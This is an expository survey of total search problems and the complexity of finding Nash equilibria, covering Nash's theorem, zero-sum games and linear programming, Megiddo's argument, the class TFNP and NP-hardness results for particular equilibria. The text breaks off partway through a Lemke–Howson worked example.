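# Total search problems and the computation of equilibria: from Megiddo's argument to the present

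## Games, equilibria and efficient computation

In a total search problem, every input has at least one solution, and the task is to compute one. The best-known example comes from game theory, which studies situations where what each person gets depends on everyone's actions. In 1950 John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, a choice of one strategy per player such that no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Economists use this solution concept (a rule for which outcomes of a game or market count as stable) to predict how bidders and firms will behave and to design auctions and markets.

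Nash proved that an equilibrium exists. How long it takes to find one is a question for complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies problems by the running time they require. An efficient method has existed for decades for two-player games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. For games in general, finding an equilibrium turned out to be an unusual problem that the standard tools for measuring difficulty did not fit.

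### Games and Nash's theorem

A finite game has a finite number of players, each with a finite list of actions, or pure strategies. For every combination of actions, a table gives each player's payoff, a number that measures how much that player likes the outcome. With two players, the table can be written as two matrices, $A$ for the row player's payoffs and $B$ for the column player's. Each matrix has $m$ rows, one for each of the row player's actions, and $n$ columns, one for each of the column player's actions.

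Players may also randomize. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, so the row player picks a vector $x$ of nonnegative numbers that sum to one, the column player picks a similar vector $y$, and their expected payoffs are $x^TAy$ and $x^TBy$. The pair $(x,y)$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$x^TAy \ge \tilde{x}^TAy \ \text{ for every } \tilde{x}, \qquad x^TBy \ge x^TB\tilde{y} \ \text{ for every } \tilde{y}.$$

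An equilibrium is pure if neither player randomizes. These conditions can be verified with $m+n$ checks, one for each action, even though there are infinitely many possible deviations. The payoff of a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs of its actions, so it cannot exceed the payoff of the best single action. For the same reason, a mixed strategy is a best reply exactly when every action it uses with positive probability earns the highest payoff available.

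We use that last fact to find equilibria by hand. For example, two friends want to spend the evening in the same place but disagree about which one. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Top and Left form a pure equilibrium because either player would drop to 0 by switching alone. Bottom and Right form another. In the other two cells, both players get 0, and either would gain by switching alone.

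There is also a mixed equilibrium. Suppose the row player chooses Top with probability $p$ and the column player chooses Left with probability $q$. Top then earns the row player $2q$ and Bottom earns $1-q$. The row player will randomize only if these are equal, so $q = 1/3$. The column player earns $p$ from Left and $2(1-p)$ from Right, so by the same reasoning $p = 2/3$. Each player's payoffs therefore determine the other player's probabilities. The friends end up in the same place with probability only $4/9$. The expected payoff is $2q = 2/3$ for the row player and $p = 2/3$ for the column player, so both do worse than in either pure equilibrium. No equilibrium has just one player randomizing, because that player would have a single best reply to the other's fixed action. The game therefore has three equilibria.

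Nash proved the general theorem twice, in 1950 and 1951, and both proofs rest on a fixed-point theorem. The 1951 version uses Brouwer's, by which every continuous map from a closed ball (or any set of the same shape, such as the set of all mixed-strategy profiles) to itself leaves some point where it is. Nash wrote down a map that shifts each player's probabilities toward actions that are doing better than that player's current mixture. If $g_i \ge 0$ is the amount by which action $i$ beats the mixture, or zero if it does not, the new probability is

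$$x_i' = \frac{x_i + g_i}{1 + \sum_k g_k}.$$

At least one action played with positive probability does no better than the average, so its $g_i$ is zero. A fixed point leaves that action's probability unchanged, so the denominator must be 1. Then every $g_k$ is zero and no action does better than the mixture, which is the definition of equilibrium.

Brouwer's theorem doesn't locate the fixed point, and applying Nash's map repeatedly need not converge. For two players, trying every combination of actions they might use is sure to find an equilibrium, because fixing which actions each player uses turns the equilibrium conditions into linear equations and inequalities. But if the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, there are $(2^m-1)(2^n-1)$ combinations, which is nine for the game above and more than $10^{30}$ when each player has fifty actions. The Lemke–Howson algorithm of 1964 avoids this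 exhaustive search, but it still takes exponentially many steps on some games.

### What counts as efficient

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that a fixed polynomial in the size of the input bounds the number of steps. This definition is useful because polynomials grow much more slowly than exponentials. On an input of size $n = 100$, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs more than $10^{30}$.

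The standard theory deals with decision problems, whose answer is yes or no. Its central example is satisfiability. The input is a logical formula in variables that can be true or false, and the question is whether some assignment makes the whole formula true. The formula

$$(a \lor b) \land (\lnot a \lor c) \land (\lnot b \lor \lnot c)$$

is satisfiable: make $a$ and $c$ true and $b$ false. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ assignments to try, but anyone who already has a good one can demonstrate it in a moment. Problems with this feature make up the class NP. In the definition that McLennan and Tourky (2008), in *Imitation Games and Computation*, give, a decision problem is in NP if every yes-instance has a "witness" that a polynomial-time procedure can check. The class P contains the decision problems that some algorithm solves outright in polynomial time.

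The class coNP is defined like NP, but with short witnesses for the answer *no*. It includes the problem of deciding whether a formula has no satisfying assignment. One assignment is enough to prove that a formula is satisfiable, but nobody knows a form of evidence for unsatisfiability that is always short. Most complexity theorists believe there is none, which is to say that NP ≠ coNP. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, since P = NP would make P, NP and coNP the same.

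Solving a search problem means finding an object, not just deciding whether one exists. For satisfiability, a fast decision procedure also gives a fast way to find a satisfying assignment. Given a satisfiable formula with $n$ variables, we set the first variable to true and check whether the remaining formula is still satisfiable. If it isn't, we set the variable to false. Repeating this for each variable produces an assignment after about $n$ checks. This method doesn't help find a Nash equilibrium, because every finite game has one, so the answer to the existence question is always yes.

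Complexity theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction from problem $Q$ to problem $P$ consists of two efficient maps. The first turns any input for $Q$ into an input for $P$, and the second turns any solution of that $P$-input back into a solution of the original. If $P$ has a fast algorithm, then so does $Q$. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also lies in NP. Satisfiability was the first problem proved NP-complete, by Stephen Cook in 1971 and independently by Leonid Levin. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) illustrates another, the clique problem, with the task of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Tens of thousands of NP-complete problems reduce to one another, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

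Reductions work between search problems too, and McLennan and Tourky supply a neat one for games. An imitation game is a two-player game in which both players have the same list of actions and the second player earns 1 for matching the first and 0 otherwise. It seems a very special case. Yet take any two-player game $(A,B)$, add a constant so that all payoffs are positive (which changes no equilibrium), and form the matrix

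$$C = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & A \\ B^T & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

In any equilibrium of the imitation game, the first $m$ entries and the last $n$ entries of the imitator's mixed strategy, each rescaled to sum to one, form an equilibrium of the original game. For the two friends, after adding 1 to every payoff, one equilibrium of the imitation game has the imitator playing $(1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 1/3)$. The two parts rescale to $(2/3, 1/3)$ and $(1/3, 2/3)$, which is the mixed equilibrium from before. A fast algorithm for imitation games would therefore give a fast algorithm for every two-player game, so making one player's payoffs trivial does not make equilibria easier to find.

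Whether P equals NP was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow believes that they differ and does not expect to live to see a proof. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that satisfiability needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$, even with only three variables per clause. The refutation does not imply P = NP, because satisfiability could still require time far above any polynomial. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. The refutation had lowered it from 97% to 95%, and a proof of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP had raised it part of the way back.

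All of these statements are about worst cases and large inputs. As Fortnow points out, P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and even if P ≠ NP, programs could still work well on the formulas people care about. The same caution applies to results about equilibria.

### The size of a game

Whether an algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the input depends on how the input is written down. For two players with $m$ and $n$ actions, this is easy, since a table of the payoffs has $2mn$ numbers. With $k$ players who have two actions each, there are $2^k$ combinations of actions, and each needs $k$ payoffs. Ten players require 10,240 numbers, and fifty require about $5.6 \times 10^{16}$. An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of such a table may therefore count as efficient in theory but be useless for a game with fifty players.

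Real situations with many participants usually have structure that allows a shorter description. If each of the fifty players cares only about their own action and those of three neighbours, sixteen numbers per player suffice, or 800 in total. A traffic network can replace a table of every combination of routes, and so can a small program that computes payoffs on request. Such descriptions are called succinct, and an efficient algorithm must run in time polynomial in their length. Finding an equilibrium can then be much harder than when the full table is given, because a running time exponential in the short description may be only polynomial in the size of the table.

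### Zero-sum games and linear programming

In a two-player zero-sum game, the column player loses whatever the row player wins, so $B = -A$ and one matrix describes the game. John von Neumann proved the basic theorem about such games in 1928, more than two decades before Nash proved his.

Consider a cautious row player who wants the best payoff that no opponent can take away. Against a known mixture $x$, the worst the column player can do is to pick the column with the smallest expected payoff (mixing columns only averages them). So the row player should choose $x$ to make that smallest number as large as possible. Call the number $v$, and the problem becomes

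$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize } \ & v \\
\text{subject to } \ & \textstyle\sum_i x_i A_{ij} \ge v \quad \text{for every column } j,\\
& \textstyle\sum_i x_i = 1, \quad x_i \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

This is a linear program: a linear quantity to maximize, under linear constraints. The column player has a matching one, which is to choose $y$ so as to minimize a ceiling $w$ on what the row player can get:

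$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize } \ & w \\
\text{subject to } \ & \textstyle\sum_j A_{ij}\, y_j \le w \quad \text{for every row } i,\\
& \textstyle\sum_j y_j = 1, \quad y_j \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The largest payoff the row player can guarantee, $v$, is at most the smallest upper limit the column player can enforce on that payoff, $w$, so $v \le w$. Von Neumann's minimax theorem is that $v = w$. This follows from linear programming duality, since the two players' programs are duals and duals have equal optimal values. The optimal $x$ and $y$ are then a Nash equilibrium, because the row player cannot get more than $w$ against $y$, the column player cannot hold the row player below $v$ against $x$, and the pair yields exactly that amount.

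For example, let $A$ have rows $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. If the row player plays the first row with probability $x$, the expected payoffs against the two columns are $3x-1$ and $1-2x$. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at $x = 2/5$, so the row player can guarantee an expected payoff of at least $1/5$. By the same calculation, the column player can keep that payoff to at most $1/5$ by playing the first column with probability $2/5$.

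George Dantzig devised the first practical method for linear programs, the simplex method, in 1947. The constraints define a many-sided solid, and the method moves along its edges from corner to corner, improving the solution as it goes. It is fast in practice, but in the worst case the common versions visit exponentially many corners. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved in 2001 that a little randomness in the data makes the running time polynomial. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) explains this result for lay readers. In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan had shown that a different algorithm, the ellipsoid method, solves every linear program in polynomial time. This was the first such worst-case guarantee, and it meant that equilibria of zero-sum games could be computed efficiently.

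Khachiyan's bound depends on the number of bits needed to write the data down, so longer numbers mean more arithmetic operations as well as slower ones, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. A ten-by-ten game with thousand-digit payoffs could take many more steps than one with three-digit payoffs. For a strongly polynomial algorithm, the bound on the number of operations depends only on the problem's dimensions. Whether linear programming has such an algorithm was the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list for the twenty-first century. OpenAI answered it on November 24, 2026 with an AI-generated algorithm, which Faisal (2026) describes as deterministic in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*.

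For a zero-sum game with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, this means that the number of additions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons needed is polynomial in $m$ and $n$, whatever the payoffs. The problem was already in P, so the gain is mostly theoretical for payoffs of ordinary length. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information, in which two players and chance move a token between positions in full view. This is a larger change, because no polynomial-time algorithm for those games was known before.

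Besides being fast to solve, zero-sum games don't require the players to coordinate on an equilibrium. All equilibria of a zero-sum game yield the same payoffs, and a row strategy from one combined with a column strategy from another is also an equilibrium. Each player can therefore solve their own linear program without knowing what the other has computed. The two friends do have to coordinate, because if one plays Top, from the first pure equilibrium, and the other plays Right, from the second, both get nothing.

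It is possible to see exactly where the linear program breaks down. McLennan and Tourky write the equilibrium conditions for a general two-player game, with all payoffs positive, as

$$u + Ay = \mathbf{1}, \quad v + B^Tx = \mathbf{1}, \quad u, v, x, y \ge 0, \quad u\cdot x = 0, \quad v \cdot y = 0,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are now vectors that record how far each action falls short of the best one. Any solution other than $x = y = 0$ gives an equilibrium once $x$ and $y$ are rescaled to sum to one. Everything here is linear except the last two conditions, which require that each action be either unused or among the best. In a zero-sum game duality delivers those conditions for free. In a general game they have to be imposed, they multiply unknowns together, and linear programming no longer applies. (It does still apply to correlated equilibrium, a looser solution concept in which the players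 may act on a shared random signal.)

Two players with opposed interests can find their equilibrium efficiently, which raises the question of whether anything similar holds when their interests are not opposed. McLennan and Tourky call the general two-player problem "seemingly a small step beyond linear programming". In 2001 Christos Papadimitriou ranked its complexity, along with that of factoring, as "the most important concrete open question on the boundary of P".

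## Megiddo's argument that finding an equilibrium is not NP-hard, 1988 to 1991

When nobody can find a fast algorithm for a problem, researchers usually try to prove it NP-hard. In May 1988 Nimrod Megiddo, of IBM's Almaden Research Center, showed that this was very unlikely to work for finding equilibria of two-player games. *A Note on the Complexity of P-matrix LCP and Computing an Equilibrium* deals with two problems that look quite different, but in both every input has a solution, and the proof needs little more than that.

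### The linear complementarity problem

An input to the linear complementarity problem, or LCP, is a square matrix $M$ with $p$ rows and a vector $q$ with $p$ entries. The task is to find vectors $w$ and $z$ such that

$$w = Mz + q, \qquad w \ge 0, \quad z \ge 0, \qquad w^Tz = 0.$$

Since no entry is negative, the last condition means that for each $i$ at least one of $w_i$ and $z_i$ is zero. Cottle and Dantzig posed the problem in this form in the late 1960s, in *Complementary Pivot Theory of Mathematical Programming*, as a common framework for linear programming, quadratic programming and two-player games.

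McLennan and Tourky's equilibrium conditions, for example, become an LCP if we put $z = (x, y)$ and $w = (u, v)$, set every entry of $q$ to 1, and let $M = -C$, where $C$ is the matrix of their imitation game. We need a solution other than $z = 0$.

Some LCPs have no solution. For example, if $p = 1$ and both $M$ and $q$ are $-1$, then $w = -z - 1$, which is negative for every $z \ge 0$. Deciding whether an arbitrary LCP has a solution is NP-hard.

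Megiddo's note concerns matrices for which this cannot happen. A principal minor of $M$ is the determinant that remains after deleting some of the rows and the columns with the same numbers. A P-matrix is a matrix whose $2^p - 1$ principal minors are all positive. For example,

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

has principal minors 2, 2 and 3. Take $q = (-3, -1)$. To solve the LCP by hand, we choose for each $i$ whether $w_i$ or $z_i$ is zero, which gives four cases, and solve the linear equations in each. Only one case works, with $z = (3/2, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1/2)$.

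With a P-matrix, the LCP has exactly one solution for every $q$. To see why there is at least one, we can rewrite the equation as $q = w - Mz$. For each $i$, we can build $q$ using either the $i$-th unit vector (with weight $w_i$) or the $i$-th column of $-M$ (with weight $z_i$). Each set of $p$ choices spans a cone, and the LCP has a solution if $q$ lies in at least one of the $2^p$ cones.

Two cones that differ in a single choice share a wall. The determinant of the chosen vectors equals a principal minor of $M$, up to a sign that flips with each swap. If all the principal minors are positive, each swap changes the sign of the determinant, so the old and new vectors lie on opposite sides of the wall.

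We start inside the cone of unit vectors and walk in a straight line to $q$, choosing the starting point so that the line avoids the edges where several walls meet. When we leave a cone through a wall, we always enter the neighbouring cone. A straight line crosses a convex cone in a single stretch, so we never return to a cone we have left. There are finitely many cones, so we must reach $q$ while inside one of them. This proves that a solution exists, but the proof does not rule out that the line crosses exponentially many cones.

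Recognizing a P-matrix is also hard. The title of *The P-matrix problem is co-NP-complete* states the result. So that the problem makes sense for every input, we can let the solver return either a solution of the LCP or a principal minor that is not positive. At least one of the two always exists, and both are easy to check. (Later work placed this version of the problem in both PPAD and PLS.)

### From a reduction to a proof of unsatisfiability

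*How to fit large complexity classes into TFNP* (2024) calls the two maps of a reduction $f$ and $g$. The map $g$ receives the original input and a solution to the instance that $f$ produces, and it must return a correct answer for every such solution. To reduce satisfiability to another problem in this way, we count "none" as the correct answer for a formula with no satisfying assignment.

Suppose that satisfiability reduced to finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, and let $\varphi$ be any formula.

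1. The function $f$ turns $\varphi$ into a game. Since $f$ runs in polynomial time, the game is not much larger than the formula.
2. By Nash's theorem, this game has an equilibrium $y$, whether or not $\varphi$ is satisfiable. With two players and rational payoffs, there is always one whose probabilities are fractions of polynomial length.
3. Given $\varphi$ and $y$, the function $g$ returns a satisfying assignment or "none", and it has to be right whichever equilibrium it receives. It therefore returns "none" for every equilibrium if $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable and for no equilibrium if $\varphi$ is satisfiable.
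4. So if $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable, $y$ is a short proof of that fact. To check it, we compute $f(\varphi)$, compare payoffs to confirm that $y$ is an equilibrium, and run $g$ to see that it returns "none".

Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof of unsatisfiability. Every problem in coNP reduces to unsatisfiability, so NP would contain coNP, and by symmetry the two classes would be equal. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is therefore not NP-hard unless NP = coNP.

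If the reduction existed, anyone with the right list of probabilities $y$ could quickly convince us that no assignment satisfies the formula, however long it took to find $y$. Complexity theorists who believe that NP ≠ coNP therefore doubt that the reduction exists.

Dropping the condition "unless NP = coNP" would require proving P ≠ NP. If P = NP, then $g$ could ignore the game and solve the formula directly, so satisfiability would reduce trivially to finding equilibria, and the equilibrium problem would be NP-hard.

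Step 2 depends on the number of players. Nash had already given a three-player game with rational payoffs whose equilibrium probabilities are irrational, so they cannot be written exactly as fractions. In 1989 it was open whether Megiddo's result extends to games with more than two players. The argument carries over to approximate equilibria, which have short descriptions for any number of players.

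### Several calls and random choices

A more liberal kind of reduction solves the formula using equilibria of a series of games, where each game depends on the equilibria already found. Megiddo and Papadimitriou (1991) observed in *On total functions, existence theorems and computational complexity* that Megiddo's argument still works if the reduction algorithm is deterministic. The proof of unsatisfiability is then the list of all the games and their equilibria. We can check each equilibrium, then rerun the algorithm with these equilibria to confirm that it produces the same games and ends with "none".

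Randomized reductions, which toss coins and only have to be right with high probability, are harder to deal with. We could try to turn one into a proof by tossing the coins ourselves and having someone else supply the equilibria. But a game may have several equilibria, and a dishonest supplier who has seen the coins could choose among them to steer the reduction to a wrong answer. The reduction's error bound doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the choice of equilibria doesn't depend on the coins.

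Mahmoody and Xiao (2009) obtained a weaker conclusion in *On the Power of Randomized Reductions and the Checkability of SAT*. If satisfiability had a randomized reduction to any total problem with easily checked solutions, it would have an instance checker. An instance checker is an efficient randomized algorithm that takes a formula and a program that may not solve satisfiability correctly. It gives the right answer for the formula if the program is always right. Otherwise, except with small probability, it either gives the right answer or reports that the program is faulty.

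The proof uses Richard Beigel's theorem that if two problems reduce to each other by randomized reductions, a checker for one gives a checker for the other. A total problem with easily checked solutions always has a checker, because we can test any solution that a program returns, and a program that returns no solution must be wrong. Such problems already reduce to satisfiability, so a reduction in the opposite direction would give satisfiability a checker.

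This is much weaker evidence than a proof that such a reduction would imply NP = coNP. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan had asked about twenty years earlier whether satisfiability has an instance checker, and Mahmoody and Xiao report no widely held belief either way. Their result mostly indicates that a randomized reduction from satisfiability to Nash equilibrium would be hard to find, since it would settle that question. When a problem has only one solution per input, such as writing a number as a product of primes, the supplier cannot choose which solution to return. A randomized reduction from satisfiability to such a problem would give short interactive proofs of unsatisfiability, which complexity theorists consider unlikely.

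More is known about randomized reductions between total problems. In *Randomized Separations in Black-Box TFNP*, Kiselev considers reductions that can query their input but cannot inspect the circuit that produces it. Kiselev proved that if a complete problem for PPAD, or for any of several related classes, has a randomized reduction of this kind to a total problem, then it also has a deterministic one to the same problem.

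### The class TFNP

Nothing in Megiddo's argument is special to games. It works whenever solutions always exist, are short and are easy to check. Megiddo and Papadimitriou collected the problems with these properties into a class, TFNP, for "total functions in NP". Formally, a problem in TFNP is a relation $R(x, y)$ between inputs and solutions such that

- a polynomial-time algorithm decides whether $R(x, y)$ holds,
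- the length of $y$ is at most a fixed polynomial in the length of $x$, and
- for every $x$ there is at least one $y$ with $R(x, y)$.

The class brings together problems from number theory, optimization, topology and game theory.

| Input | Solution | Why one exists | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole number above 1 | Its prime factors | Every such number is a product of primes | Multiply the factors and test that each is prime |
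| Cities and the distances between them | A round trip that no exchange of two roads shortens | Some round trip is the shortest | Try every exchange |
| A map from a cube to itself, a bound on how fast it changes, and a number $\varepsilon > 0$ | A point that the map moves by less than $\varepsilon$ | Brouwer's theorem | Apply the map once |
| A two-player game | A Nash equilibrium | Nash's theorem | Compare the payoffs of all actions |
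| A matrix $M$ and a vector $q$ | A solution of the LCP, or a principal minor that is not positive | The straight-line walk | Substitute, or compute one determinant |

In 1991 nobody had a deterministic polynomial-time test for primality, so a solution to the factoring problem also had to include a proof that each factor is prime. Vaughan Pratt had shown in 1975 that every prime has a short proof of primality.

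TFNP is closely related to NP ∩ coNP, the class of decision problems in which both answers have short proofs. Each problem in NP ∩ coNP gives a total search problem, which is to find a proof of the correct answer. Conversely, if a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can answer a yes-or-no question by calling a solver for a TFNP problem, then the question is in NP ∩ coNP, because the list of calls and solutions proves the answer, whether it is yes or no. For example, a solver for factoring lets us decide whether a number has a prime factor below 1,000, and the complete list of prime factors proves the answer either way.

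A fast algorithm for every problem in TFNP would therefore imply P = NP ∩ coNP. The obvious way to prove the converse is to adapt the variable-by-variable method for satisfiability, which repeatedly asks whether some solution begins in a certain way. This can fail for a total problem with many solutions, because a *no* may have no short proof, so the question may lie outside NP ∩ coNP. If the solution is unique, it proves the answer either way, and the method works.

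If P = NP, then every problem in TFNP has a polynomial-time algorithm. A proof that finding an equilibrium is hard would therefore also prove P ≠ NP. The best available evidence of hardness has to come from comparing total problems with one another.

For NP, a single complete problem serves as the standard of comparison. One such problem is to decide, given a checking program, an input and a time limit, whether some witness makes the program accept within that limit. This problem is complete because we can reduce any problem in NP to it by plugging in that problem's own checking program.

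The same construction fails for TFNP. We would have to restrict it to checking programs that accept some witness for every input, and no algorithm can tell which programs do. If we also allowed other programs, some instances would have no solution and the problem would no longer be total.

Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2018), in *Towards a unified complexity theory of total functions*, report a strong belief that TFNP has no complete problem. They compare it with UP and BPP, which are also defined by a promise about every input. UP requires that no input have more than one witness, and BPP requires that the fraction of random choices leading to acceptance never be close to one half. For both classes, complexity theorists have constructed oracles (extra functions that every algorithm may consult) relative to which no complete problem exists. Pavel Pudlák proved a similar result for TFNP. These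 results show that standard methods won't produce a complete problem, but they can't rule one out unconditionally, because if P = NP, all problems in TFNP reduce to one another.

Goldberg and Papadimitriou also constructed a complete problem for a large part of TFNP. Its input is a circuit that, given a number $j$, outputs line $j$ of a formal proof. The proof has exponentially many lines, two of which contradict each other. The rules of the proof system never lead from true statements to false ones, so at least one line must break the rules, and the task is to find such a line. They call this problem Wrong Proof and showed that the main known subclasses of TFNP, including PPAD and PLS, all reduce to it. Those subclasses have complete problems of their own because each is built around one theorem that guarantees a solution, so we can know that a program's problem is total without inspecting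 the program.

### Asking for a particular equilibrium

The year after Megiddo's note, Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, proved that many questions about Nash equilibria are NP-hard, which they considered relevant to whether economists should use the concept. For two players, it is NP-complete to decide whether a game has an equilibrium that

- gives every player an expected payoff of at least $r$,
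- avoids certain actions, or uses all of certain actions with positive probability, or
- has each player use at least, or at most, a given number of actions.

Deciding whether a game has only one equilibrium is coNP-complete. Deciding whether it has an equilibrium that uses at most $k$ actions is hard even for zero-sum games, although linear programming quickly finds some equilibrium of any such game. For correlated equilibria, linear programming answers all of these questions in polynomial time except the one about using at most $k$ actions.

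Gilboa and Zemel's main construction starts from the clique problem, which asks whether some $k$ of $n$ people are all friends with each other. Each player names one of the $n$ people and earns 1 if the two people named are friends, slightly more if they are the same person, and 0 otherwise. A player can instead bet on whom the other will name. A correct bet earns $k$ and heavily penalizes the other player, which deters players from naming anyone with probability much above $1/k$. An equilibrium with a payoff just above 1 for each player exists exactly when there is such a group of $k$ friends.

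In *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm found a single reduction from satisfiability that covers most of these questions. The version they published in 2008 turns a formula with $n$ variables into a two-player game. Both players have the same actions: every literal (a variable or its negation), every variable, every clause, and one extra action $f$.

| Own action | Against a literal | Against a variable or clause | Against $f$ |
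|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | $n-1$, but $n-4$ against its own negation | $n-4$ | $0$ |
| Variable | $n$, but $0$ if the literal belongs to this variable | $n-4$ | $0$ |
| Clause | $n$, but $0$ if the clause contains the literal | $n-4$ | $0$ |
| $f$ | $n-1$ | $n-1$ | $\varepsilon$ |

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. If both players choose $f$, they are in equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would get 0 instead of $\varepsilon$.

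Suppose the formula has a satisfying assignment, which makes $n$ literals true, one for each variable. Let both players choose each of those literals with probability $1/n$, so that each earns $n-1$. A player who switches to a variable gets 0 with probability $1/n$ and $n$ otherwise, which averages to $n-1$. Switching to a clause earns at most $n-1$, because a satisfied clause contains at least one of the $n$ literals. Switching to $f$ also earns $n-1$, and switching to a false literal earns less. Neither player can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium.

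The game has no other equilibria. When the opponent isn't playing $f$, a player can always get $n-1$ by playing $f$, so in any other equilibrium both players must average at least $n-1$. Their payoffs never add up to more than $2n-2$, and add up to at most $2n-4$ if either plays a variable or a clause, so both must play only literals and $f$. A player whose opponent sometimes plays $f$ does better with $f$ than with any literal, so both must play only literals.

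If a player chose the two literals of some variable with total probability below $1/n$, the opponent could play that variable and earn more than $n-1$. The two literals of each variable therefore have total probability exactly $1/n$. The players must also avoid contradicting each other, so for each variable they both choose the same literal. The chosen literals form an assignment. If it left some clause unsatisfied, a player could switch to that clause and earn $n$.

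The number of equilibria is thus the number of satisfying assignments plus one. Conitzer and Sandholm give the example

$$(x_1 \lor \lnot x_2) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_2),$$

which is true when the two variables have the same value. The game has nine actions per player and three equilibria. In one, both players mix equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$; in another, they mix equally between $\lnot x_1$ and $\lnot x_2$; and in the third, both play $f$.

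Deciding whether a game has a second equilibrium is therefore as hard as deciding whether a formula is satisfiable, and counting equilibria is as hard as counting satisfying assignments. Conitzer and Sandholm also point out in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* that the players get $n-1$ each if the formula is satisfiable and they coordinate on a satisfying assignment, but only $\varepsilon$ each otherwise, where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the highest total equilibrium payoff to within any fixed factor, even in games without negative payoffs. Gilboa and Zemel's construction does not give this result.

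Megiddo's argument doesn't apply to these questions because the answer can be *no*. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the game has no second equilibrium that could serve as a proof. The equilibrium in which both play $f$ exists whether or not the formula is satisfiable, so it can't be used to tell the two cases apart. An algorithm that only has to find an equilibrium could answer "both play $f$" for every game of this form and always be right. Gilboa and Zemel made the same distinction in 1989, citing Megiddo's note and pointing out that their results don't imply that finding an arbitrary equilibrium is NP-hard.

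With two players, the questions that Gilboa and Zemel proved NP-hard are also in NP, apart from uniqueness, which is in coNP. Once we know which actions each player uses, linear programming finds the probabilities. With three or more players, those probabilities may be irrational. Later papers, cited in *Inapproximability Results for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2016), proved many such questions for these games ∃ℝ-complete, which means they are equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

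The complexity of a much weaker solution concept also depends on whether a solution is guaranteed to exist. In *Avoiding the Worst*, Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) consider players who don't randomize and only have to avoid an action that is strictly worse than all their alternatives. They prove that deciding whether all players can do this at once is NP-complete in games whose payoffs are computed by circuits. In potential games, where a single function records each player's gain or loss from switching, all players can always do this. Finding such a combination of actions there is PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem of finding a local optimum by step-by-step improvement.

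## Classes defined by the reason a solution exists, 1964 to 1994

TFNP seems to have no complete problem, so complexity theorists looked for smaller classes that do. In *On the Complexity of the Parity Argument and Other Inefficient Proofs*, Papadimitriou (1994) grouped total problems by the argument that guarantees a solution. Many existence proofs describe a huge graph and rely on a simple fact about graphs, for example that a path with a beginning must also have an end. Such a proof is little help in finding the solution, because the path may be exponentially long. Each such fact defines a class, whose complete problem is to find the object that the fact guarantees in a graph that a circuit describes.

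Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson had already described such a path for two-player games in 1964, in an algorithm that follows it to an equilibrium.

### The Lemke–Howson algorithm

As an example, von Stengel (2021), in *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games*, uses a game with three rows and two columns:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Row 2** | 2, 2 | 5, 4 |
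| **Row 3** | 0, 3 | 6, 0 |

The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, from the matrix $A$, and the second is the column player's, from $B$.

We label the rows 1, 2 and 3 and the columns 4 and 5. A pair of strategies has an action's label if the action is unused or is a best reply to the other player's strategy. If a label is missing, some player is using an action that is not a best reply, so the equilibria are exactly the pairs that have all five labels.

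We compute with the earlier equations $u + Ay = \mathbf{1}$ and $v + B^Tx = \mathbf{1}$, where all variables are nonnegative and $u$ and $v$ measure how far each action falls short of the best one. Row $i$ contributes its label when $x_i = 0$ or $u_i = 0$, and column $j$ does when $y_j = 0$ or $v_j = 0$. We rescale $x$ and $y$ only at the end, so that each sums to one.

The algorithm starts at $x = y = 0$. This point has all five labels because no action is in use, but it isn't a pair of strategies, and von Stengel calls it the artificial equilibrium. We choose one label to drop, say 2, and raise $x_2$ from zero. Then $v_1 = 1 - 2x_2$ and $v_2 = 1 - 4x_2$, so $v_2$ reaches zero first, at $x_2 = 1/4$, and we stop. Column 2 is now a best reply, which gives us label 5, but we already had that label because $y_2 = 0$. We can therefore raise $y_2$ without losing label 5, and we continue until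 another variable reaches zero.

Each such step is a pivot, as in the simplex method. Four of them lead to an equilibrium.

| Pivot | Raise | First to reach zero | Label gained | $x$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_2$ | $v_2$ | 5 | $(0, 1/4, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ |
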